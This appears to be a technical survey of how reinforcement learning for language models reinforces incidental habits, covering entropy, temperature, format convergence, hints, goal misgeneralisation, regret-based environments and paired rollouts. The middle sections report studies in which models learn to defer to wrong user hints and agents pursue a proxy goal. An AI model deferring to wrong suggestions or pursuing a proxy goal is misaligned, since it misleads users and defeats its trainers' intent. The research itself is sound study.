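Reinforcement learning tends to lower a model's token entropy, which means the model concentrates its probability on fewer tokens. Researchers call a drop to very low entropy "entropy collapse". *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) traces it mainly to tokens with positive advantages. A successful rollout consists largely of tokens the model already favoured, so reinforcing it makes those tokens even more likely.

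At a fixed temperature, rollouts without the habit become rarer as the habit becomes more likely. Once the habit in the first example reaches 99.9%, T = 1.5 reduces it only to 99%, or about one rollout without the habit in every six groups of 16. Restoring the average of two per group would take a temperature of about 3.5, but Zhuang and colleagues found that their model trained satisfactorily only below 1.4. Liu and colleagues saw the same pattern in training, where a high temperature delayed entropy collapse but entropy kept falling.

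The starting temperature can also affect whether entropy rises or falls during training. In *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1*, entropy started at about 0.15 with T = 0.6 and stayed below 0.2. With T = 0.85 it rose from 0.26 to 0.38, and with T = 1.0 it fell from 0.4 to 0.22, ending lower than with T = 0.85. The researchers suspect that the highest temperature produced too many failures early on, which drove the model back to safe choices.

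An entropy bonus acts on the model's own probabilities, and so provides something that outcome reward lacks, a pull on habits that make no difference to success. With a bonus of weight α, the pull on the habit from the first example is

α q(1 − q) ln(q / (1 − q))

where q is the habit's share. This offsets the push from reward when p₁ − p₀ = ασ ln(q / (1 − q)). In *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025), a weight of 0.005 prevented collapse better than 0.001 and gave higher test scores. At q = 95% and σ = 0.5, even the larger weight offsets a difference in success rate of only 0.7 percentage points. It could slowly undo a habit that grew by luck, but not one whose apparent benefit is 24 points, like that of "let me double-check".

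Raising the weight on the entropy bonus can also cause problems. *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) attributes failures of the plain bonus to the huge number of possible tokens and the length of the responses, and applies the bonus only to selected tokens. Liu and colleagues call a fixed weight brittle and prefer a small KL penalty, which discourages the model from drifting from a saved copy of itself, together with a looser upper clipping limit. Raising that limit from 20% to 40% doubles how much a rare token's probability can increase in each update before clipping applies.

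Other trainers vary the temperature during the run. *GLM-4.5* (2025) describes raising it whenever the average reward levels off. Zhuang and colleagues found that raising it by 0.1 every 50 steps worked about as well as a steady rise, but raising it by 0.05 every 25 steps, which is the same average rate, reduced accuracy.

The temperature can also change within a single rollout. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) describes starting each rollout above T = 1 and lowering the temperature as the text gets longer. This should suit habits that follow from an early choice of approach, since it varies that choice without making later calculations less accurate. But models often open with stock phrases or a restatement of the question, so some of the high-temperature sampling varies those openings instead of the approach.

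Zhuang and colleagues instead raised the temperature only for the tokens the model was most uncertain about. Average accuracy on four benchmarks was 26.7%, compared with 24.6% at a uniform temperature of 1.2. However, the share of AIME 2025 problems that the model solved at least once in 256 attempts fell from 53.3% to 40.5%. The method also seems badly suited to removing habits, because the model is more certain of a habit's tokens when the habit is more entrenched, so the method is less likely to raise their temperature.

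It is hard to restore variety that a model has lost in training by raising its sampling temperature. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) reports that on one set of competition problems, raising a trained model's temperature from 0.6 to 0.9 increased its token entropy from 0.22 to 0.47, the level of the original model at 0.6. But in *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026), raising the temperature of a trained Qwen3-4B from 0.6 to 0.8 reduced the share of 120 AIME problems that it solved at least once in 256 attempts from 61.4% to 59.1%. Sampling from the original model, but substituting the trained model's top choice wherever the two disagreed, reached 67.5%. The two papers tested different models, but their results fit the view that token entropy is a poor measure of how many approaches a model will try.

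### Sampling one way and updating another

A policy-gradient update assumes that the rollouts came from the policy it is improving. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) explains that temperature can break this assumption because sampling at T draws from rescaled probabilities, which match the model's own only at T = 1. If rollouts are sampled above T = 1 but the trainer calculates gradients at T = 1, the batch contains too many unlikely tokens. At T = 1.5, the 5% alternative to the habit turns up about 2.5 times as often as the update assumes.

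The trainer could correct for this by weighting each rollout by the ratio of its two probabilities, but these ratios become extreme over long texts. The error-free run of 100 tokens in the earlier example would need a weight of about 35, so a few rollouts would dominate the update. Trainers usually apply the same temperature in the update as in sampling instead. Zhuang and colleagues found that matching the temperatures gave better results and steadier training than leaving them unmatched, especially early on.

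For incidental habits, a mismatch between the sampling temperature and the temperature used in the update matters most when rollouts in the same group have different temperatures. Suppose half the group is sampled at T = 1 and half at T = 1.5, with success rates of 37% and 1%. Rollouts without the habit come mostly from the T = 1.5 half, so they succeed only 11% of the time, against 20% for rollouts with it, even though the habit doesn't affect success. If the update uses each rollout's own temperature, the pushes for and against the habit still cancel on average. If it uses T = 1 for every rollout, it penalises the alternative to the habit for failures that the higher temperature caused.

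Mixed-temperature groups can still look harmless on an accuracy test. Zhuang and colleagues combined T = 1.0 with four temperatures between 1.8 and 2.1 and matched the accuracy of T = 1.0 alone. But with four temperatures around 3, accuracy was 51%, compared with 56% for the best single setting.

*Look Inward to Explore Outward* (2026) trains a policy to choose the sampling temperature using the same reward as the task, and reports better reasoning and steadier training than with fixed or scheduled temperatures. But that reward doesn't encourage the policy to preserve variation that doesn't improve the score, and the policy may learn to lower the temperature for choices where departing from a habit happens to coincide with failure.

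### Convergence on one format

*Echo Chamber* (2025) provides the clearest evidence that reinforcement learning can settle on a style the model learned in earlier training. Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues trained small models from scratch so that they knew what was in each one's training data. The data included three sets of solved mathematics problems, each in a recognisable format: TinyGSM puts each solution in a Python function, OpenMathInstruct1 uses Python in a different layout, and OpenMathInstruct2 uses ordinary language. They then rewarded the models for correct answers to grade-school problems, mostly using PPO, an older algorithm related to GRPO.

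A 150-million-parameter model trained on all three formats switched almost entirely to TinyGSM's within the first pass through the problems, which was also when its accuracy rose fastest. The share of problems it solved at least once in 64 attempts fell towards the end of training. Making the KL penalty ten times as strong preserved some answers in ordinary language and reduced accuracy only slightly, but with GRPO the model converged on TinyGSM's format even with the stronger penalty.

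The format the model converged on was usually the most accurate one at the start, so reward for accuracy probably explains much of the convergence. In one run the model initially wrote 62% of its answers in the OpenMathInstruct1 format and 28% in TinyGSM's, but it still moved to TinyGSM's. When the researchers doubled the amount of OpenMathInstruct1 in the original training data, the model converged on that format instead, although TinyGSM's was more accurate at the start, and its final accuracy was lower. One-billion-parameter models tended to answer in ordinary language.

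The choice of quotation marks is closer to an incidental habit. A model trained only on TinyGSM at first put sometimes single and sometimes double quotation marks around the text describing each function, then settled on one kind during reinforcement learning. Python treats the two alike, so the choice could not have affected whether an answer was correct. The experiment doesn't show whether that kind became more common because it accompanied better solutions, by chance, or because training changed parameters it shares with other behaviours.

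Later work suggests that models don't inevitably converge on one style, since those in *Select and Improve* kept a mixture. However, that experiment varied the problems, and Zhao and colleagues sampled at T = 0.7 throughout. A single-token habit with a probability of 95% at T = 1 appears in 98.5% of rollouts at T = 0.7, so alternatives were rarer in their rollouts than they would have been at T = 1.

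None of the studies described here measured an incidental habit while varying the temperature. Zhuang and colleagues came closest when they recorded response length under different schedules. The longest responses, averaging 1,025 tokens, came with the best single-attempt accuracy, but they did not test whether the extra length contributed to that accuracy. The case for using temperature against incidental habits is therefore an inference from the arithmetic and from studies of accuracy and entropy. It could be tested directly by training Zhao and colleagues' small models at several temperatures and counting the quotation marks in their responses.

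## How far do varied prompts and environments go?

A higher temperature changes which rollouts a model produces, but it doesn't change what earns reward. A trainer can also vary the task so that an incidental habit succeeds only in some cases, while the intended skill succeeds in all of them. For example, copying a user's suggested answer earns reward as long as the suggestions are right. If the trainer makes some of them wrong, copying loses reward on those prompts, but working out the answer still earns it.

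This suits GRPO, which compares rollouts from the same prompt. All the rollouts in a group get the same suggestion, right or wrong, but only some follow it, so their rewards show how much following it helped or hurt on that prompt. The net effect over many prompts depends on how often the suggestions are right and how well the model does without them.

Varying prompts and environments requires tasks on which the habit can lower the reward. For a habit of following suggestions, a trainer can easily supply a wrong one, but writing "let me double-check" doesn't lower the reward on any arithmetic problem. Varying the problems might still weaken the phrase's association with a useful list of known quantities if the model writes one without the other on some kinds of problem, which isn't guaranteed.

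### Hints that are sometimes wrong

Soubki and colleagues varied the accuracy of hints while training Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a half-billion-parameter model. Each prompt contained an arithmetic question, such as (36 + 22) × 6, with four options and a line proposing one of them. Only a correct answer earned reward. In five conditions, the hint was right 10, 25, 50, 75 or 90% of the time. In a control condition, the prompt said that the user had offered no guess. The researchers ran every condition with three random seeds, and each seed used the same questions in every condition. Each run had 100 updates, with 16 new questions per update and eight responses per question.

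To measure deference, they asked the model each of 512 other questions twice, with a different wrong hint each time. The score is how often the model picks a particular wrong option when the hint recommends it, minus how often it picks that option when the hint recommends another wrong one. A model that ignores hints scores 0, even if it always answers A, and a model that copies every hint scores 1. The test hints used wordings that had not appeared in training, so a high score also means deference carried over to new phrasings.

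Changing the hint had almost no effect on the answers of models trained with no hints or with hints that were right 10% or 25% of the time. Models trained with hints that were right at least half the time ended up following almost every wrong hint. The Price equation's cumulative estimate, averaged over seeds, finished within 0.033 of the measured change in each condition, so the accounting works on a real language model as well as in the simulation.

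However, a hint that is right half the time is useful when there are four options, because a random guess is right only 25% of the time. The 16-token limit on responses also left almost no room for working. For a model that couldn't do the sum immediately, copying the hint was the better policy.

The formula for the net push shows how much better. Take a model that guesses, choosing each option a quarter of the time. If the hint is right, rollouts that match it always succeed and the rest always fail, so the push towards the hinted option is

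0.25 × 0.75 × 1 / 0.433 = +0.433

If the hint is wrong, rollouts that match it always fail, but the others succeed only a third of the time:

0.25 × 0.75 × (−1/3) / 0.433 = −0.144

A right hint therefore pushes three times as hard as a wrong one. The average push is zero when hints are right 25% of the time and +0.144 when they are right 50% of the time. At 10% it is −0.087, which should teach the model to avoid the hinted option. But choosing at random among the other three would raise its success rate only from 25% to 30%, and 100 updates may have been too few for the model to learn to avoid the hint.

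Deference in the 50% condition was thus at least partly a result of hints helping the model earn reward. The experiment shows that reinforcement learning responds to how useful hints are in training, and that the resulting habit persists when they stop being useful. It is weaker evidence that a useless habit can become more common because it occurs alongside a useful one.

A model that can solve the problems gains reward by following hints only if the hints are right more often than it would be without them. A model with 80% accuracy would lose reward by copying hints that are right half the time, but would gain reward by copying hints that are right 90% of the time. Repeating the experiment with such a model would show whether deference can grow when it doesn't increase reward. The published sweep covers only one small model. It also has no condition with hint accuracy between 25% and 50%,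 so it leaves open whether deference appears as soon as hints beat chance or only when they beat it by a wide margin.

Timing probably matters too. If the model above sees a wrong hint while it is still guessing, about 90% of groups of eight contain at least one success, so the update can favor ignoring the hint over following it. Once the model follows hints 99% of the time and guesses among the other options in the remaining 1%, fewer than 3% of those groups contain a success, and the rest produce no update. A trainer who adds wrong hints after the habit has formed may therefore see little effect.

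### Moving the coin

Some of the clearest evidence about varied environments comes from agents that play video games. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and must get past obstacles to reach a coin. A generator can produce as many different levels as the trainer wants, but it always puts the coin at the far right.

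In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on 100,000 of these levels and then tested them with the coin at random positions. The agents still avoided obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but behaves as if it had a different goal from the one that earned reward. The 100,000 layouts did not prevent this because running right led to the coin in every one.

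When the researchers placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels, agents went for the coin far more reliably, and increasing that share helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a replication in which the coin could appear anywhere in the rightmost fifth of a training level. This limited variation was enough for the agent to handle coins placed anywhere in the level at test time.

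Success rates in this game can mislead, because an agent that runs right will collect some coins by accident. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained only with the coin at the right collected it in 59% of 50,000 test levels with random coin positions. The paper raises the question of whether the agent was aiming for the coin or picking it up in passing. To account for accidental collection, Langosco and colleagues estimated how often an agent that couldn't see the coin would hit it. Even their agents trained only with the coin at the end missed it less often than such an agent would.

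In another game, a little variation was not enough to prevent an incidental habit. An agent trained in mazes with cheese in the upper right corner learned to go to that corner, and still went there when the cheese was elsewhere. Langosco and colleagues then trained agents with the cheese placed at random within regions of different sizes around the corner. The agents kept relying on location until the region was quite large, perhaps because heading for the corner still brought them close to the cheese.

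### Choosing environments by regret

Roboticists call this domain randomisation. A controller trained in one simulator may depend on that simulator's exact friction or lighting, so roboticists vary such settings during training, hoping the real world will fall within the range. The usual references are Josh Tobin and colleagues' 2017 work on simulated images and Xue Bin Peng and colleagues' 2018 work on simulated physics.

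Domain randomisation trains an agent to maximise its average score, which gives rare cases little weight. If scores run from 0 to 1 and a habit fails in only 1% of training levels, the habit lowers the agent's average by at most 0.01, and training may never close such a small gap. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) prove more generally that if training gets only within ε of the best possible average, and the habit fails in at most a share ε of levels, training can produce an agent that follows the habit everywhere.

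They propose training on the levels where the agent has the most regret, which they define as

regret(π, θ) = max V(π′, θ) − V(π, θ)

where V(π, θ) is the average score of policy π on level θ, and the maximum covers all possible policies π′. For an agent that always heads for the corner, regret is close to zero when the cheese is in the corner and can approach 1 when it is somewhere else. A program that looks for high regret would thus choose mostly levels of the second kind, even if they are rare in the original mix. Looking for low scores would work less well, since an impossible level always scores zero. Its regret is also zero, so the program wouldn't waste time on it.

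In theory, an agent that keeps its worst-case regret within ε of the minimum will score within ε of the best possible on any mix of the available levels. The researchers had to approximate this, and compared their approximations with domain randomisation in three simple grid worlds. Domain randomisation worked only when the habit failed in at least about 10% of training levels in two worlds, and about 1% in the third. In the world with cheese in the corner, all the regret-based methods worked when the habit failed in 1% of levels. The most advanced method also edited levels to create similar ones, and used the exact best score for each level. It worked in all three worlds at every nonzero share of such levels the researchers tried, down to one in 100,000.

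But a trainer seldom knows the best possible score, so the more practical version of the method used the highest score seen so far on each level. This version did worse than domain randomisation in a world where the agent needs keys to open chests and earns reward only by opening them. The agent trains mostly where chests are plentiful, and may learn to collect every key it can find. In levels with few chests, where that habit wastes time, it rarely reached a high score by chance. The method therefore underestimated the agent's regret on those levels and trained the agent on them too little.

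Regret-based training depends less on foresight than putting wrong hints in prompts does, because nobody has to name the habit. But it finds only habits that reduce the score on some available level. Always using double quotation marks, for example, doesn't lower a model's score on any programming task, so the habit causes no regret and the method would never select a task to correct it. The generator or the editing program must also be able to produce the levels on which a habit fails. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also assume that the reward is reliable on those levels, although a scoring rule is most likely to be wrong in unusual cases.

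### Cues, tools and formats

Most recent studies that vary tools or formats when training language models report how well the model performs, not which habits it acquired. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured a habit in *Spurious Tool Use*. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 500 factual questions, for which a web search is useful, and 500 mathematics problems, for which running Python is useful. In one condition, every factual question but no mathematics problem ended with an instruction to put the final answer between "answer" tags.

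After 30 training steps, the model searched the web in 23.4% of attempts at DeepMath mathematics problems with this instruction and 1.7% without it. A tag resembling a web-index label had an even larger effect on grade-school problems from GSM8K, raising the search rate from 0.9% to 40.1%. Models trained without such cues showed differences of less than two percentage points.

No training prompt in that condition combined the cue with a mathematics problem, so the reward never bore on what to do there. The searching presumably reached those prompts through shared parameters. Yang and colleagues then gave the "answer" instruction to some mathematics problems too, which changed the share of cued examples that called for a search:

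| Cued training examples that called for a search | Extra searches with the cue, DeepMath (points) | Extra searches with the cue, GSM8K (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 21.7 | 9.5 |
| 90% | 12.1 | 9.0 |
| 80% | 11.7 | 8.4 |
| 70% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 60% | 1.4 | 0.0 |
| 50% | 2.1 | 0.7 |

The habit was still clear when 20% of cued examples were counterexamples, and had nearly vanished when 30% were. So the trainer may not need to remove the association completely. But Yang and colleagues ran each condition only once, and the drop between 20% and 30% might be less sharp over several runs. The figure also doesn't apply to the hint experiment, in which following the hint itself earned reward. An unnecessary search, by contrast, usually earns nothing, and the model can ignore its results.

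The habit also depended on what the model was learning. When the researchers instead attached code-like cues to the mathematics problems, the model used Python only slightly more on factual questions. Its accuracy in mathematics had stayed between 45% and 50% during training, while its accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to 75%. Attaching the code-like cues to factual questions increased searching by at most 3.5 points. The researchers conclude that the association forms when the model is learning to use a tool well, and is stronger when the cue's meaning suits the tool. A trainer could therefore miss the habit by checking for it early in a run or with a meaningless test tag.

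Formats for calling tools can become cues in the same way. A model may have to write the same web search request in JSON, XML or some other notation, depending on the software around it. *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes training a coding model on many such templates, and reports that the model consistently handled format changes better as more templates were added. *K2-Horizon* (2026) combined three ways of presenting tools with three ways of calling them, for nine combinations, but did this in a training stage before reinforcement learning.

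By contrast, *ACLArena* (2026) reports converting all its training tasks to one format, arguing that several notations for the same operation split up the training signal and make it harder for skills to transfer between tasks. The disagreement may come partly from how the variety arises. *ACLArena* describes datasets that each arrive with their own format, so a format would indicate the kind of task, much as the "answer" tags did. Using one format removes that cue but gives the model no practice with others. Assigning formats at random within every task would remove the cue and keep the practice, but the model would have more notation to learn. Neither approach comes with a measurement of incidental habits, so this is an inference from Yang and colleagues' results.

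### What the variety costs

Each new environment needs tasks that the model can sometimes solve and a checker that scores them correctly. A faulty checker can reinforce a new habit while the trainer is trying to remove an old one, and even random rewards can change a model's habits. Small formatting errors matter too. *K2-Horizon* describes a bug in which the model sometimes wrote "date_of_birth" where a tool required "dob". Fixing it raised accuracy on a function-calling benchmark from 74.65% to 76.98% across six combinations of formats.

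Finding the right amount of variation takes repeated training runs. Langosco and colleagues' small game-playing agents each took about 30 hours to train on a graphics processor. Testing six proportions of moved coins with three seeds each, as many runs as in Soubki and colleagues' sweep, would take about 540 hours. A developer of a large language model could hardly run an equivalent sweep for each suspected habit.

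Variation also takes training time from the main task, unless it changes only a detail of that task. An arithmetic question with a wrong hint still trains arithmetic, but if a fifth of each batch goes to a separate environment, the trainer needs 25% more updates to cover the same number of prompts from the main task. Formats also differ in length. In *K2-Horizon*, presenting tools in Markdown took roughly 18.5% fewer tokens than in JSON, and the developers chose Markdown as the default for use after training.

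Some kinds of variety take less work to add. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) proposes adding small amounts of irrelevant information to what an agent observes, without altering its task, and reports better performance in unfamiliar domains. This could discourage an agent from reacting to the kinds of detail the trainer adds, but it would not separate a habit from reward if the habit depends on something the trainer leaves unchanged.

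Environments from one source are likely to share such features. CoinRun's generator varied the obstacles but kept the coin in the same place. In another of Langosco and colleagues' mazes, the target moved around but was always a yellow line. When they offered the trained agent a red line and a yellow gem instead, it went to the gem 89% of the time. Varying the target's position had not separated its colour from its shape, so the agent could earn the same reward in training by pursuing either one.

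Removing one cue can even make a model rely more on another. *DeShortcut-Align* (2026) describes a safety training method that first discourages a reasoning model from reacting to particular words. Over the first 40 steps, the model shifted towards formatting cues. The researchers had included a second component for formatting, which brought the model's reliance on it 42.9% below the baseline. If the model had shifted to a feature they had not thought of, they would have had no component to counter the shift and no measurement to detect it.

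Finally, a model can keep a habit for just one kind of environment. The models in *Select and Improve* learned to match their reasoning style to the problem, and a model could likewise learn to copy hints only where they tend to be right. Soubki and colleagues generated their test questions the same way as their training questions, so the low scores after training with unreliable hints are evidence only about arithmetic. The same model might still defer to a user's suggestion about history or medicine.

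## What do paired rollouts show that ordinary ones do not?

The phrase "let me double-check" doesn't lower the reward on any arithmetic problem, so varying the problems is a poor way to find out whether the phrase helps. A trainer can instead vary the phrase itself by producing one rollout with it and one without it for each prompt, keeping everything else as similar as possible, and scoring both. The difference in reward estimates the phrase's effect on that prompt, and the average difference over many prompts estimates its overall effect.

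Ordinary rollouts show only an association between a trait and reward. In the earlier example, the phrase went with success only because it tended to follow a useful list of known quantities. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives a medical example. If doctors give aggressive treatment to the patients they sense are sickest, the treatment will be associated with poor outcomes in hospital records even if it helps. In a paired comparison, the trainer decides where the phrase goes, so its presence no longer depends on whether the list is there. Comparing outputs that already contain a trait with those that don't, as OpenAI did for words that name creatures, is an easier first check, but it can't rule out that something else, like the list, explains the difference.

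### Four ways to make a pair

Editing the prompt works well when the trait is a response to something in the prompt. Soubki and colleagues measured deference this way, by asking each question twice, with a different wrong hint each time. To vary a habit in the model's own writing, the trainer has to ask for it or forbid it, and the instruction can have other effects. A model told not to write "let me double-check" may also stop checking. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar criticism of pairs produced by asking for a kind answer, because the kind answer may also differ from the ordinary one in other ways.

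The trainer can also write the first words of the answer and let the model continue. Shao and colleagues did this by making every answer begin with a sentence announcing a solution in Python. Qwen2.5-Math-7B had previously chosen to write code in 65% of its answers. It got 60.9% of those right and 28.0% of the rest, or about 49% overall. The added sentence raised overall accuracy by 15.0 points to about 64%, which is higher than the 60.9% the model got right when it chose to use code. The sentence may therefore have helped in some way besides adding code, although the model may also have been choosing code for harder problems.

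Branching suits habits that appear later in a rollout. The trainer stops the rollout just before the phrase, adds the phrase to one copy and something else to the other, and lets the model finish both. Everything before the branch is identical, so luck in the early steps can't affect the difference between the copies' results. Luck after the branch still can, so each copy needs several continuations. *Beyond Uniform Credit* (Khandoga, Yuan and Sankarapu, 2026) describes an earlier method, VinePPO, that scores reasoning this way, by sampling continuations from intermediate points. That sampling showed that most tokens in a solution make no difference to the chance of solving the problem.

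In branching, the text that replaces the phrase affects what the pair compares. If the trainer only bans the phrase, the model may go straight to its final answer or try a new approach, and the pair then compares the phrase with that alternative. If the model uses tools, the trainer also has to restore every file and web page to its state at the branch.

Rewriting a finished answer usually takes the least compute, but it shows only whether the grader rewards a trait. Branching also shows whether the trait helps the model reach a better answer. If the grader scores only the final answer, removing "let me double-check" afterwards can't change the score, even if writing the phrase had led the model to catch a mistake. A trainer who relied on rewriting alone could therefore mistake a useful habit for an incidental one.

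### Rewriting both members of the pair

Language models are convenient for rewriting answers, but they tend to change more than they were asked to. Reber and colleagues found that GPT-4o nearly always corrected spelling mistakes, even when told to change only one trait. Comparing the original with the rewrite then also measures the effect of better spelling.

Their solution is to rewrite twice. For an answer that has the trait, a language model removes the trait and then puts it back. The estimate compares the two rewrites and ignores the original:

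effect = R(trait removed, then restored) − R(trait removed)

Reber and colleagues tested double rewriting on film reviews by measuring the effect of starting with a vowel, which should not affect the score. They added misspellings only to the reviews that started with a vowel. One of these scored −7.6. Its first rewrite, which started with a consonant, scored −5.6, and so did a second rewrite that started with a vowel again. Comparing the original with the first rewrite puts the effect of the opening vowel at −2.0. Comparing the two rewrites puts it at zero, because the rewriter corrected the spelling in both. As the researchers added more misspellings, the error in the single-rewrite estimate grew, but the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero.

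Reber and colleagues prove that the method works on average under two assumptions. The accidental changes must not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and their effect on the score must simply add to the trait's effect. Changes in length could easily violate the first assumption, because a model asked to shorten an answer may drop facts, and one asked to lengthen it may invent some. The two rewrites would then have the same spelling but different content.

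The correction changed the results for several widely used reward models, which are networks trained on human preferences to score answers that a program can't check. A simple comparison of long and short answers made the effect of length look much larger than double rewriting did. One reward model, designed partly to reduce a preference for length, had improved less than the simple comparison suggested and may have started to penalise complexity. Rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost about $60, so a trainer can afford such a check. But Reber and colleagues measured only the reward models' scores, and note that it is unclear how a sensitivity in those scores affects a language model trained on them.

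### The saving in rollouts

Pairs can also reduce the number of rollouts needed for a given precision. Suppose that rollouts succeed 60% of the time with a trait and 50% without it. Rewards are 1 or 0, so their variances are 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If the rewards in a pair have a correlation of ρ, the variance of their difference is

0.24 + 0.25 − 2ρ√(0.24 × 0.25)

This variance is 0.49 for unrelated rollouts and about 0.10 when ρ is 0.8. Dividing it by the number of pairs and taking the square root gives the standard error of the average difference. For the true difference of 0.1 to be two standard errors from zero, the standard error must be 0.05, which requires 0.49/0.0025 = 196 unrelated pairs but only 40 matched ones.

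A correlation of 0.8 is optimistic, because the maximum at these success rates is about 0.82. At 0.8, adding the trait turns a failure into a success in about 10.4% of pairs and a success into a failure in 0.4%. With a correlation of 0.4, the trainer would need 118 pairs.

Part of the saving comes from using the same prompt for both rollouts, which GRPO already does. In the earlier batch of easy prompts with a 90% success rate and hard ones with 10%, the outcomes of two independent rollouts for the same prompt have a correlation of 0.64. Where prompts differ this much in difficulty, also matching the text of the rollouts can add only a modest saving.

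### Testing many traits at once

A trainer who tests 20 suspected traits separately needs a new set of pairs for each. A factorial design uses the same rollouts to test all 20. For each rollout, the trainer tosses a separate coin for each trait to decide whether to include it. Any given trait then appears in about half the rollouts, and the other 19 are about equally common in the rollouts with it and those without it. Comparing the two groups gives the trait's average effect.

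The table shows the number of rollouts needed for a standard error of 0.05, using the success rates above for each trait.

| Traits tested | Separate unmatched comparisons | Separate matched pairs (ρ = 0.8) | One factorial design |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 392 | 80 | 392 |
| 5 | 1,960 | 400 | 392 |
| 20 | 7,840 | 1,600 | 392 |

Even when the pairs are closely matched, the factorial design needs slightly fewer rollouts than the paired design for five traits and about a quarter as many for 20. The advantage grows when the pairs match less well.

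A trait's average effect can hide the fact that it helps in some combinations and hurts in others. To measure how one trait changes the effect of another, the trainer has to compare four groups of about 98 rollouts, which doubles the standard error. Getting it back to 0.05 takes about 1,570 rollouts, and 20 traits form 190 pairs. Testing many traits also produces false alarms, since about one in 20 traits with no effect will appear to matter at a threshold of two standard errors. Raising the threshold to three makes false alarms rare, but a true difference of 0.1 then takes about 880 rollouts to reach the threshold.

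The combinations can also be hard to produce. A rollout can't be both a bulleted list and a single paragraph, and a model given 20 style instructions may do worse at the task. A factorial design is probably more practical for rewriting finished answers than for controlling how a model writes them.

### Counterfactual credit

Trainers can also ask how the result would have changed if the model had done something else at each action in a rollout. This method, called counterfactual credit, is meant to replace the single advantage that GRPO assigns to all the tokens in a rollout.

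The idea is older than language models. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) traces it to work from 2001 on "difference rewards", which pay each member of a team the difference between the team's reward and what the team would have earned without that member. *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (2017) introduced a version called COMA. A separate network, the critic, estimates the team's expected reward Q for any combination of actions. Each agent's advantage is

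Q(actions taken) − Σ π(a′) Q(actions with a′ in place of this agent's)

where the sum covers everything that the agent might have done, and the other agents' actions stay fixed. Suppose an agent makes its usual choice 80% of the time, and the expected reward is 0.6 with that choice and 0.5 with the alternative. The average is 0.58, so the usual choice has an advantage of +0.02 and the alternative −0.08. If both choices have the same expected reward, both advantages are exactly zero, even when the team gets lucky. GRPO reaches zero for a useless token only on average over many rollouts. COMA learned faster and performed better than similar methods in battles from the video game StarCraft, but it depends on the critic's estimates being accurate.

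Meulemans, Schug and colleagues, in *Would I have gotten that reward?* (2023), avoid replaying the alternatives. Their method, COCOA, compares how often the agent takes an action before a given reward with how often it takes the action in general:

w = P(action | state, reward) / P(action | state) − 1

A positive w means the action makes the reward more likely. The calculation has to take the preceding state into account. In the earlier example, "let me double-check" appears in 62% of successes and 50% of all rollouts, which would give w = 0.24. Among rollouts that already contain a list, it appears in 80% of successes and 80% of rollouts, so w is zero.

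An earlier method measured whether an action helped the agent reach a later state, rather than a reward. Meulemans and colleagues prove that this method is no better than REINFORCE if every sequence of actions leads to a different state. This happens with text, because the state includes every word written so far, so every word looks essential to reaching it. Predicting the reward instead avoids this problem, but COCOA has to learn the first probability in the formula, which changes whenever the policy does. In *Improving Reward-Based Hindsight Credit Assignment*, Ramesh, He and colleagues (2026) found that even with perfect predictions, COCOA learned slowly when rewards along the way were noisy. Their correction helped, but ordinary methods with a critic remained preferable when useful feedback came soon after an action.

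### Masking spans and changing the verdict

Khandoga and colleagues applied counterfactual credit to language models solving grade-school mathematics problems. They masked up to ten spans of each solution, such as a calculation or a sentence, one at a time, by replacing each with meaningless padding of the same length. The more masking a span lowered the probability of the solution's final answer, the more weight its tokens got in the update. In three models with 1.7 to 3 billion parameters, accuracy was 0.8 to 1.1 percentage points higher than with uniform credit. Reversing the weights made accuracy worse than with uniform credit in all three. With three random seeds per condition, only one of the gains in final accuracy was statistically significant.

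For 3.5% of the 13,737 spans the researchers analysed, masking the span made the solution's final answer, right or wrong, more probable. They call these spans distractors and suggest that uniform credit reinforces harmful text. But in an incorrect solution, a span that makes the wrong answer less probable may be a good step that the model later did not use. The researchers note that 76% of distractors came from incorrect solutions, but so did 83% of all spans, so distractors were less common in incorrect solutions (3.2% of spans) than in correct ones (4.9%).

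Masking also puts padding in the middle of a text, where it doesn't normally appear in a model's input. Khandoga and colleagues acknowledge that some of the drop in probability may therefore come from the unusual input. The extra calculations lengthened training by 32% to 74%, and the method brought no consistent gain on programming problems. It also wouldn't remove a useless phrase, because the lowest weight a span can get is 0.5, so a successful rollout still reinforces it. Text outside the detected spans gets the usual weight of 1.

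In *Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit*, He, Wu and Wang (2026) kept each rollout fixed and varied what they told the model about it. In one prompt, they lavishly praised the solution and said a verifier had found it correct. In the other, they condemned the solution and said it was wrong. They then measured how each prompt changed the probability of every token in the solution. If these changes indicated which tokens had helped, the two prompts should have moved a token's probability in opposite directions. But among tokens whose probability changed appreciably under both prompts, more than 91% moved in the same direction.

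The changes were largest for words such as "But", "Therefore" and "Wait", and very small for numbers and mathematical symbols. He et al. concluded that the changes measure how sensitive a token is to the prompt, not what it contributes, and reduced the credit of the most sensitive tokens by up to 20%. This raised accuracy on the 2025 AIME from 36.7% with ordinary GRPO to 43.6% for a 1.7-billion-parameter model, and from 65.0% to 68.3% for a 4-billion-parameter one.

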